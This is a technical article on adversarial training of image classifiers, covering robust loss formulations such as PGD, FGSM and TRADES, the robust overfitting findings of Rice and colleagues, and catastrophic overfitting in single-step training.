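# Overfitting when adversarial robustness is built into a classifier's training loss

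## How robustness is put into the training loss

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train the network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network's answers on labelled training images are wrong or unsure. Even a very accurate network can give a confident wrong answer when someone alters an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The standard defence builds resistance to such changes into the loss. This works at first, but after some point in training, resistance keeps improving on the training images while it declines on new ones. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and they disagree about its cause.

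In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered that much, but the network got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. With $f_\theta$ for the network with weights θ, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the i-th image and its label, and ℓ for the loss on one example, the problem is

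$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

This formula does not include images close to $x_i$. Including them requires first choosing the perturbation set Δ, the set of changes an attacker may make. It usually contains all changes δ of size at most ε in some norm. Under the max norm, the most common choice, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε. The L2 norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can reach the limit.

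Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then replaced the loss at each example by the largest loss that any allowed change can cause there, the robust loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i).$$

The attacker maximises the loss over δ, and the engineer minimises that maximum over θ. The formula is appealing because if the inner maximum is small enough at some example, no allowed attack on that example can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues wrote it with an average over the whole distribution that images come from, which nobody can compute, so training uses the sum over n examples instead.

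Clean error is the share of examples the network misclassifies without an attack, and robust error is the share it misclassifies under attack. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. One such classifier has two input coordinates, weights w = (2, −1) and no bias term, and it predicts label +1 when the score w·x is positive. The example x = (0.5, 0.2) has label +1 and a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Its margin, which is the score times the label, is also 0.8, and the classifier is correct as long as the margin stays positive.

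If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the most damaging move lowers the first coordinate, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The margin becomes 2(0.5 − ε) − (0.2 + ε) = 0.8 − 3ε. It reaches zero at ε of about 0.27, so the classifier is still right at ε = 0.1, where the margin is 0.5, but wrong at ε = 0.3, where it is −0.1.

The 3 is |2| + |−1|, the L1 norm of the weights. In general a max-norm attack of radius ε lowers the margin of a linear classifier by exactly ε‖w‖₁, and this lets one write the worst-case loss in closed form. For logistic regression with bias b it is

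$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\right)\right).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this, but their printed version also multiplies the ε term by the label, which is correct only when the label is +1. In the example, the loss is 0.37 without an attack, 0.47 at ε = 0.1 and 0.74 at ε = 0.3.

The drop in margin looks modest with two coordinates, but it grows with the number of coordinates, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. At ε = 8/255, a change of 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, an attacker can move a linear score by about 96 times the average weight magnitude.

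### FGSM and PGD

A deep network has no such closed form. Its loss is not concave in δ, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, point out that gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three ways to handle the inner maximum. Gradient search gives a lower bound on it, exact combinatorial optimisation solves it, and convex relaxation gives a provable upper bound. Exact solvers become impractical at a few hundred hidden units. The training methods below mostly use gradient search, so the robust loss they minimise underestimates the real one.

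The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the loss on the clean image, then takes its gradient with respect to the pixels rather than the weights, as training would. The gradient has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. FGSM keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the linear example the signs are (−1, +1), which is exactly the worst case.

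The direction of the change to an image matters far more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise of ±ε on each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. A network trained on FGSM examples instead misclassified 17.9%.

They also concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Taken literally, this claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of linear pieces and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more breaks between pieces along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM can work as an attack even if networks are not that linear, but one straight step across that many breaks is unlikely to find the maximum loss.

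Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

1. Start from a random δ inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the attacked image x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project back into the perturbation set. For the max norm this means clipping every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
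5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection,

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\Delta\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta^{(t)}), y)\right).$$

For each batch of images, adversarial training runs the attack afresh against the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked images with δ held fixed. This step might not lower the robust loss, because changing the weights also changes the worst δ. Danskin's theorem justifies the step when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the worst δ exactly. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, and rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked training images falls steadily. Their case for PGD is also empirical. From 100,000 random starting points around a single image, the attack ended at tightly clustered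 loss values with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

### CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack

Most of the evidence on robust overfitting comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The conventional split is 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Perturbations are usually limited to a radius of 8/255 in the max norm. The small images help keep training time down, which matters because adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

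Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using seven PGD steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The same adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to measure it, and any finite attack gives only an upper bound on the true value.

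Testing with PGD can badly overstate a model's robustness, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* by retesting more than 50 published models. They traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to exactly zero when a network is almost certain of its answer. For one CIFAR-10 model, dividing the network's outputs by a constant made PGD much more effective, even though this changes none of the network's decisions.

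Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss unaffected by rescaling the logits. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack relies on repeated queries instead of gradients. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail. For 13 of the models, robust accuracy fell more than 10% below the published figure. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

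### Four versions of the loss

The simplest way to build in robustness is to train only on perturbed inputs, as in the min-max formula above. The loss has no separate term for the clean image, but the perturbation set always includes δ = 0, so a low robust loss on an example implies a low clean loss on it.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a weighted sum of clean and robust loss,

$$\alpha\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + (1 - \alpha) \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y),$$

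with FGSM standing in for the maximum. (This α is a weight between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with PGD's step size.) They set it to 0.5 and did not explore other values, because the first guess worked well enough. On MNIST the change even reduced clean test error, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from a decomposition. Robust error equals clean error plus boundary error, where boundary error is the share of examples that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Each part gets its own term in the loss:

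$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x + \delta)).$$

The second term compares the prediction on the clean image with the prediction on the perturbed one. Implementations commonly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes TRADES in that form. The label y does not appear in this term, so one can compute it on unlabelled images. For the same reason, the term does not penalize a network for giving the same wrong answer everywhere around an image, whereas the weighted sum would penalize it twice. At δ = 0 the two predictions coincide and the gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a little random noise.

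The weight 1/λ has a strong effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with different values and attacked it with 20 PGD steps:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2.0 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

With a larger network and a penalty weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.61%, compared with 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. This gap is weaker evidence for the penalty than it looks, because Rice, Wong and Kolter later matched TRADES with plain PGD training by using a network saved earlier in training (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020).

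The remaining approach runs no attack during training and penalises the input gradient instead. If ε is small, a first-order approximation of the robust loss under the max norm is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \approx \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \varepsilon \left\|\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right\|_1.$$

The L1 norm appears for the same reason as in the linear example: the attacker moves each coordinate by ε in its worst direction and the effects add up. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) gives the general rule, that the penalty should use the norm dual to the attacker's. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) accordingly interprets a gradient penalty as one-step adversarial training. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and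 Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the squared L2 norm,

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + c\left\|\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right\|_2^2,$$

where c is a fixed weight. They traced the idea to a 1992 method of Drucker and Le Cun called double backpropagation, after the extra backward pass that it needs.

The approximation underestimates the worst-case loss even in the linear example. The gradient of the logistic loss has an L1 norm of 0.93 there, so the approximation gives a loss of 0.65 at ε = 0.3. The true worst case is 0.74, because the loss curves upwards as the margin shrinks. In a deep network, the gradient can be small at the clean image even though the loss rises steeply a short distance away.

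Results for gradient penalties have been mixed. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method of Ross and Doshi-Velez on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 0%. Clean accuracy was 95.34%, practically the same as for an ordinary network, so the penalty may have been too weak to have any effect. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a much better result on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. A newer architecture trained with a gradient penalty reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 56.12% for state-of-the-art adversarial training, and used 60% of the compute needed for training with three PGD steps. Penalizing the gradient at clean images can evidently provide most of the robustness of adversarial training, at least for some networks.

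### Penalties and constraints

The weighted sum, TRADES and the gradient penalty all add a robustness term to the main loss with a weight fixed in advance. Such a term is a penalty. A constraint is a limit that a solution must satisfy, stated separately from the quantity that training minimises. With L for the clean loss, g for some measure of non-robustness, c for the weight and t for the tolerated level, the two problems are

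$$\min_\theta L(\theta) + c\,g(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta L(\theta) \ \text{ subject to } \ g(\theta) \le t.$$

(The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is a constraint too, but on the attacker.)

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that people treat these two formulations as interchangeable far too readily. The weight c sets a rate of exchange between the two quantities, while t sets the result. In the TRADES figures above, someone who needs a robust accuracy of 45% would have to train the network to find out that a weight of 1.0 falls just short, or that 2.0 overshoots by three points and lowers clean accuracy by nearly two.

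Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ t. For t = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, and its minimum is always at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit, and if c is above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is well below the limit. The two problems do agree under convexity with the right weight, but the losses of deep networks are not convex.

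Robey and colleagues minimise the robust loss while constraining the average clean loss to stay below a chosen level. This picks the most robust network among those that are accurate enough. Solving such problems usually involves dual variables, which are weights adjusted during training. Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements, and they concede that a constraint met on the training data need not hold on new data.

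That concession applies to every loss above. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks* defines its gradient penalty over the whole input space, but the computable version averages it over training images. Adversarial training and TRADES search only the neighbourhoods of training images, and their attacks may miss the worst point even there. Much of the resulting robustness carries over to new images, but Rice and colleagues found that robust error on test images starts to rise partway through training while the robust loss on training images keeps falling.

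## Robust error rises as training continues

Rice and colleagues found that running adversarial training for as long as possible is a bad idea. They trained more than 75 networks, and in every combination of dataset, norm and training method they compared, robust error on test images was lower at some earlier point than at the end. Engineers usually do train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, because error on new images tends to keep falling even after the network fits every training image. Rice and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Nakkiran and others with briefly reporting the same effect earlier under L2 attacks, but the name "robust overfitting" and most of the basic measurements come from their own paper.

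### The main experiments

The central run repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. It trains a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, which gives its layers ten times as many channels as the basic version. The training and test attacks both take ten PGD steps of size 2/255 within a max-norm radius of 8/255. Training lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

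For each run, Rice and colleagues compare the best checkpoint's robust error on the test set with the average over the last five epochs. The best checkpoint is the saved network with the lowest robust test error at any time during training.

Nothing looks unusual for the first 100 epochs. When the learning rate drops, robust test error falls sharply and soon reaches a minimum of 43.2%. It then rises to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error keeps falling.

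The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on ImageNet. All the figures below are for max-norm attacks:

| Dataset | Radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
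| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error falls slightly while robust error rises by 6.6 to 8.2 points. Someone who tracked only clean error would conclude that the extra training had helped.

The ImageNet rise is by far the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues further trained robust models that other researchers had released, and for the max-norm model they could not find logs of the original training. Its robust error was 66.4% when they started, fell to 62.7%, and then rose to an average of 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs. Clean error rose too, by 13.5 points, so this network seems to have got worse in general, not just less robust.

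Robust error for the ImageNet model trained against L2 attacks barely changed until Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.001, after which it rose from a best of 63.0% to 94.8%. On SVHN, where they started at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust error began to rise before the first scheduled drop in the learning rate. They suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN run was below it from the start.

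### TRADES run to the end

Networks trained with TRADES, which adds its robustness term as a penalty, also become less robust as training continues. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10. Their paper describes a 100-epoch schedule in which the learning rate first drops at epoch 75, but their public code stops after 76 epochs, when the network is close to its most robust. When Rice and colleagues ran that code to the end of the longer schedule used by Mądry and colleagues, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the last.

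(The rise may really be 5.6 points and not 6.5. Rice and colleagues' own version of PGD was slightly stronger than the attack in the TRADES code, and it put the best checkpoint at 45.0%. Their tables pair that number with the same final figure of 50.6%.)

An early checkpoint from plain PGD training matched TRADES, with a robust error of 42.3% on the same architecture and under the same 20-step attack. Continuing plain PGD training to the end can raise its robust error by 8.2 points, which would account for most of TRADES's original 9.6-point lead.

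Rice and colleagues tried TRADES with two training schedules and two network sizes, and found a clear decline in robust accuracy in three of the four combinations. The exception was the shorter schedule on ResNet-18, the smaller network. They attribute the exception to the schedule, which in effect stops early, and to the network's limited capacity to fit the training set.

Robust error also rose during training with single-step FGSM attacks, from 53.7% to 59.8%. Observing this rise required shortening the attack step to 7/255, because longer steps eventually led to a different failure, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapsed.

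### Learning-rate schedules

Since the rise on CIFAR-10 follows an abrupt drop in the learning rate, the abruptness itself might be to blame. Rice and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, whose best robust error under the standard schedule is 46.7%. They tried four smoother alternatives:

- lowering the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs in total
- lowering it linearly from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
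- lowering it from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 200 epochs
- a cyclic schedule that climbs from 0 to 0.2 over the first two fifths of training and then returns to 0.

Robust error eventually rose under every learning rate schedule tested. The smoother schedules gave smoother robust error curves, but none of their best checkpoints was as robust as the best one from the abrupt schedule. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding this rise, since its best checkpoint fell near the end of training. Stretching it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoints worse.

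A short cyclic schedule can avoid the rise in robust error. With FGSM training, 50 epochs of a cyclic schedule ended at a robust error of 53.2%, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. But training for fewer epochs leaves the network undertrained, and training for more brings back robust overfitting, so choosing the length of the cycle is much the same problem as choosing when to stop.

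Tuning the abrupt schedule had modest effects. Dropping the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while dropping it only to 0.05 raised the best error to 49.3%. Moving the drop earlier, to between epochs 60 and 90, gave best errors between 46.9% and 47.4%. Robust error still rose afterwards in these runs.

These experiments show that robust error can rise without a sharp drop in the learning rate. A low learning rate may still be necessary, because every schedule lowers the rate substantially at some point. The experiments do not show what would happen if the rate stayed at 0.1 for all 200 epochs.

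### Network width

The standard explanation for overfitting is that a network has too many weights for the amount of data. In ordinary deep learning, however, test error often rises and then falls again as networks get larger, a pattern called double descent, and very large networks do best. Training for longer also lets a network fit more complicated functions, so one might expect it to eventually lower test error too.

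Rice and colleagues adversarially trained Wide ResNets of many different widths and found double descent in robust error too. It appeared at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the perturbed training images, and beyond that point wider networks kept improving:

| Width factor | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
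| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 points |

Width 20 was the largest the researchers' hardware could run. The wider network has lower robust error than the narrower one at both the best and final checkpoints, but its error still rises between them by most of the amount that the narrower network's does. The rise is 1.2 points smaller, but the paper's error bars come from the last five epochs of a run rather than from repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that difference. A larger network is worth using for adversarial training, but training it to the end is still a mistake. The researchers found a clear gap between the best and final checkpoints at every width, and they concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

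### The remedies Rice and colleagues tried

If neither the schedule nor the width is at fault, the usual treatments for overfitting might still help. Rice and colleagues tried several of them on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and tuned the strength of each:

| Remedy | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 |
| L1 weight penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 |
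| L2 weight penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% (see below) | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 |

For early stopping, they held out 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. In that row, "final" means this checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint by its test error leaks information and could make the early networks look better than they are, so the held-out images also provide a check on the paper's other results. The checkpoint chosen with them had 46.9% robust error, and choosing by test error would have lowered it by only 0.2 points. That difference is much too small to explain the rise in robust error later in training.

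Early stopping lowers clean accuracy. The stopped ResNet-18 had a clean error of 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the network trained to the end with an L1 penalty.

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. Robust overfitting persisted with a weak penalty and disappeared with a strong one, but only because the network could no longer fit the training images. The training and test curves then coincided at a poor level of robustness. No setting in between matched early stopping.

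The L2 row contains a misprint. It lists a best error of 46.4%, a final error of 55.2% and a difference of 55.2, but those errors differ by 8.8. The version that Rice and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning has the same mistake. An appendix to the preprint gives the difference as 8.8 but the final error as 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0. The correct final error is probably 55.2%, because the paper's text also uses that figure and only it matches a difference of 8.8. With either figure, the L2 penalty does worse than early stopping.

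Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image. Even with the best side length, 14 pixels in a 32-pixel-wide image, robust error rose steadily during training. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. Its curves were noisy, but robust error kept falling throughout training, so mixup prevented robust overfitting to some extent. But its robust error never fell below the level reached by early stopping, and its clean error averaged 23.3% at the end.

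To test pseudo-labelled data, an ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 images from a larger collection, and these made up half of each training batch. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, more than six points better than anything else in the table. Robust error averaged 47.1% at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 4.3, but the rise of 6.9 points is misleading because the smoothed curve was nearly flat. Even late in training, robust error fluctuated over a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch. With a curve this noisy, the best checkpoint is partly luck, so 40.2% may overstate how well the method works. Still, pseudo-labelled data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping when combined with it, and later work has made much greater use of extra data.

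The table has no figure for ResNet-18 trained to the end without any remedy, so it shows how each remedy compares with early stopping but not how much of the original rise in robust error it removed. Rice and colleagues claim only the comparison with early stopping, which none of the remedies beat when they trained the network to the end.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Robust error still rises late in plain adversarial training. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, start from a standard PGD run in which robust test accuracy peaks partway through and then declines. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the robust test accuracy of the baseline methods rises sharply after the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100, then falls.

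Changing the optimiser has not solved the problem either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, with Muon, a newer one that orthogonalises its weight updates. The networks had to withstand attacks in several norms, and an image counted as robust only if every attack failed. After 10 to 15 epochs, robust accuracy was 40–44% with Muon and 25–35% with gradient descent. But in several runs the last checkpoint was again far less robust than the best one. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy on validation images under the full combination of attacks, because choosing by clean accuracy or a single norm can select the wrong one.

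This is essentially the early stopping of 2020, and researchers still use it against a single norm as well. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), for example, attacks a validation set with PGD at every epoch and uses the result to decide when to stop training. With some newer training methods, the final model is about as robust as the best checkpoint. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), ReBAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 50.72% at the best checkpoint and 50.70% at the end of training.

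### How the rise depends on ε

Ordinary training, which is adversarial training with ε = 0, shows little or no overfitting of this kind. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with max-norm radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255, for 200 epochs and with the same learning-rate drops as Rice and colleagues. At 2/255, robust test accuracy declined only slightly after its peak, and the decline was more severe at larger radii. In their main run at 8/255, a ResNet-18 was most robust at epoch 108, eight epochs after the first learning-rate drop.

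The L2 results of Rice and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Their L2 attacker could change an image by a length of at most 128/255, whereas changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 443/255. Against this weaker attacker, robust error rose by only 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, however, it rose by 5.7 points, nearly as much as under the max norm, so the size of the perturbation set cannot be the only factor. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also loose, because the max-norm network was a Wide ResNet and the L2 network was a ResNet-18.

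Above 8/255 the trend appears to reverse. Wei and colleagues report these robust accuracies:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 points |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 points |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |

They take the smaller drops to mean that very large radii reduce robust overfitting, and attribute this to the kinds of image features the network learns at each radius. But the drops may be smaller because a network that is right on 31.3% of attacked images has less robustness to lose than one that is right on 47.8%. As a share of each network's best accuracy on attacked images, the losses are 11%, 12% and 10%, which is almost no trend.

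## Sudden collapse when the training attack takes one step

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with ten PGD steps therefore takes about eleven pairs of passes per batch, while training with FGSM takes two. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed more than twenty training methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, 100 epochs took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 with FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, PGD took 7.9 hours and FGSM took 2.3.

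FGSM training often works at first and then fails within a single epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter had named this failure catastrophic overfitting earlier that year.

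Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training, saved the network every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. In a run of the same kind, recorded less often, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

### Overfitting to the attack

Catastrophic overfitting affects the training images as well as new ones, whereas robust overfitting harms only new images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define it as a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack and a sudden fall under a stronger one, on both training and test images. The network has overfitted to the weaker attack, so the problem can be detected by testing with a stronger attack, but not by comparing results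 on training and test images.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw the same collapse when they trained networks with a one-step version of DeepFool instead of FGSM. DeepFool moves an input toward the nearest decision boundary. After the collapse, the attack's perturbations became shorter, until they no longer fooled the network.

### Gradient alignment

One FGSM step finds the worst case if the gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment,

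$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y),\ \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\right)\right],$$

where each coordinate of η is random noise between −ε and ε. The cosine is 1 if the gradients at the clean and noisy images point the same way, and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the FGSM run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so PGD's extra steps had barely strengthened the attack. After the collapse, the FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in unrelated directions.

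Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a network that had collapsed in this way after training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The loss evidently rises to a peak along the attack direction and then falls, so a full-length step lands past the peak, while PGD's shorter steps can find it.

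Once the loss has this shape, FGSM training does little to undo it, because the attacked images are easy to classify and the training loss does not include the points where the network is wrong. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls attacked training images "abnormal adversarial examples" when their loss is lower than before the attack. It reports that a few of these appear before the collapse, which suggests that the loss starts to bend while the network still looks robust.

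### A network with four filters

The collapse does not require a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. Each filter computes a weighted sum over each small patch of the image, and the network sets negative results to zero.

After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. Its weights kept growing while its direction stayed the same. When the researchers set its weights to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

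The filter's output was negative on most patches of a clean image, so those patches contributed nothing to the gradient. A little noise made nearly half the outputs positive. If 4 of 100 equally weighted patches have positive outputs on the clean image, 50 on the noisy one, and 2 on both, the cosine between the two gradients is 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a very wide one-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. This helps explain why FGSM training begins well. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

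### GradAlign

If bent loss surfaces cause the collapse, keeping the gradients aligned should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, adds this penalty to the FGSM training loss with a fixed weight:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y),\ \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\right)\right].$$

The cosine does not depend on the length of the gradient, so GradAlign, unlike the gradient penalties of Ross and Doshi-Velez, does not directly push the gradient towards zero. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every radius tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Training for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that catastrophic and robust overfitting need separate treatment, although other researchers have since proposed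 over-memorisation as a common cause.

GradAlign loses much of the time that FGSM saves. Its double backpropagation made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD training.

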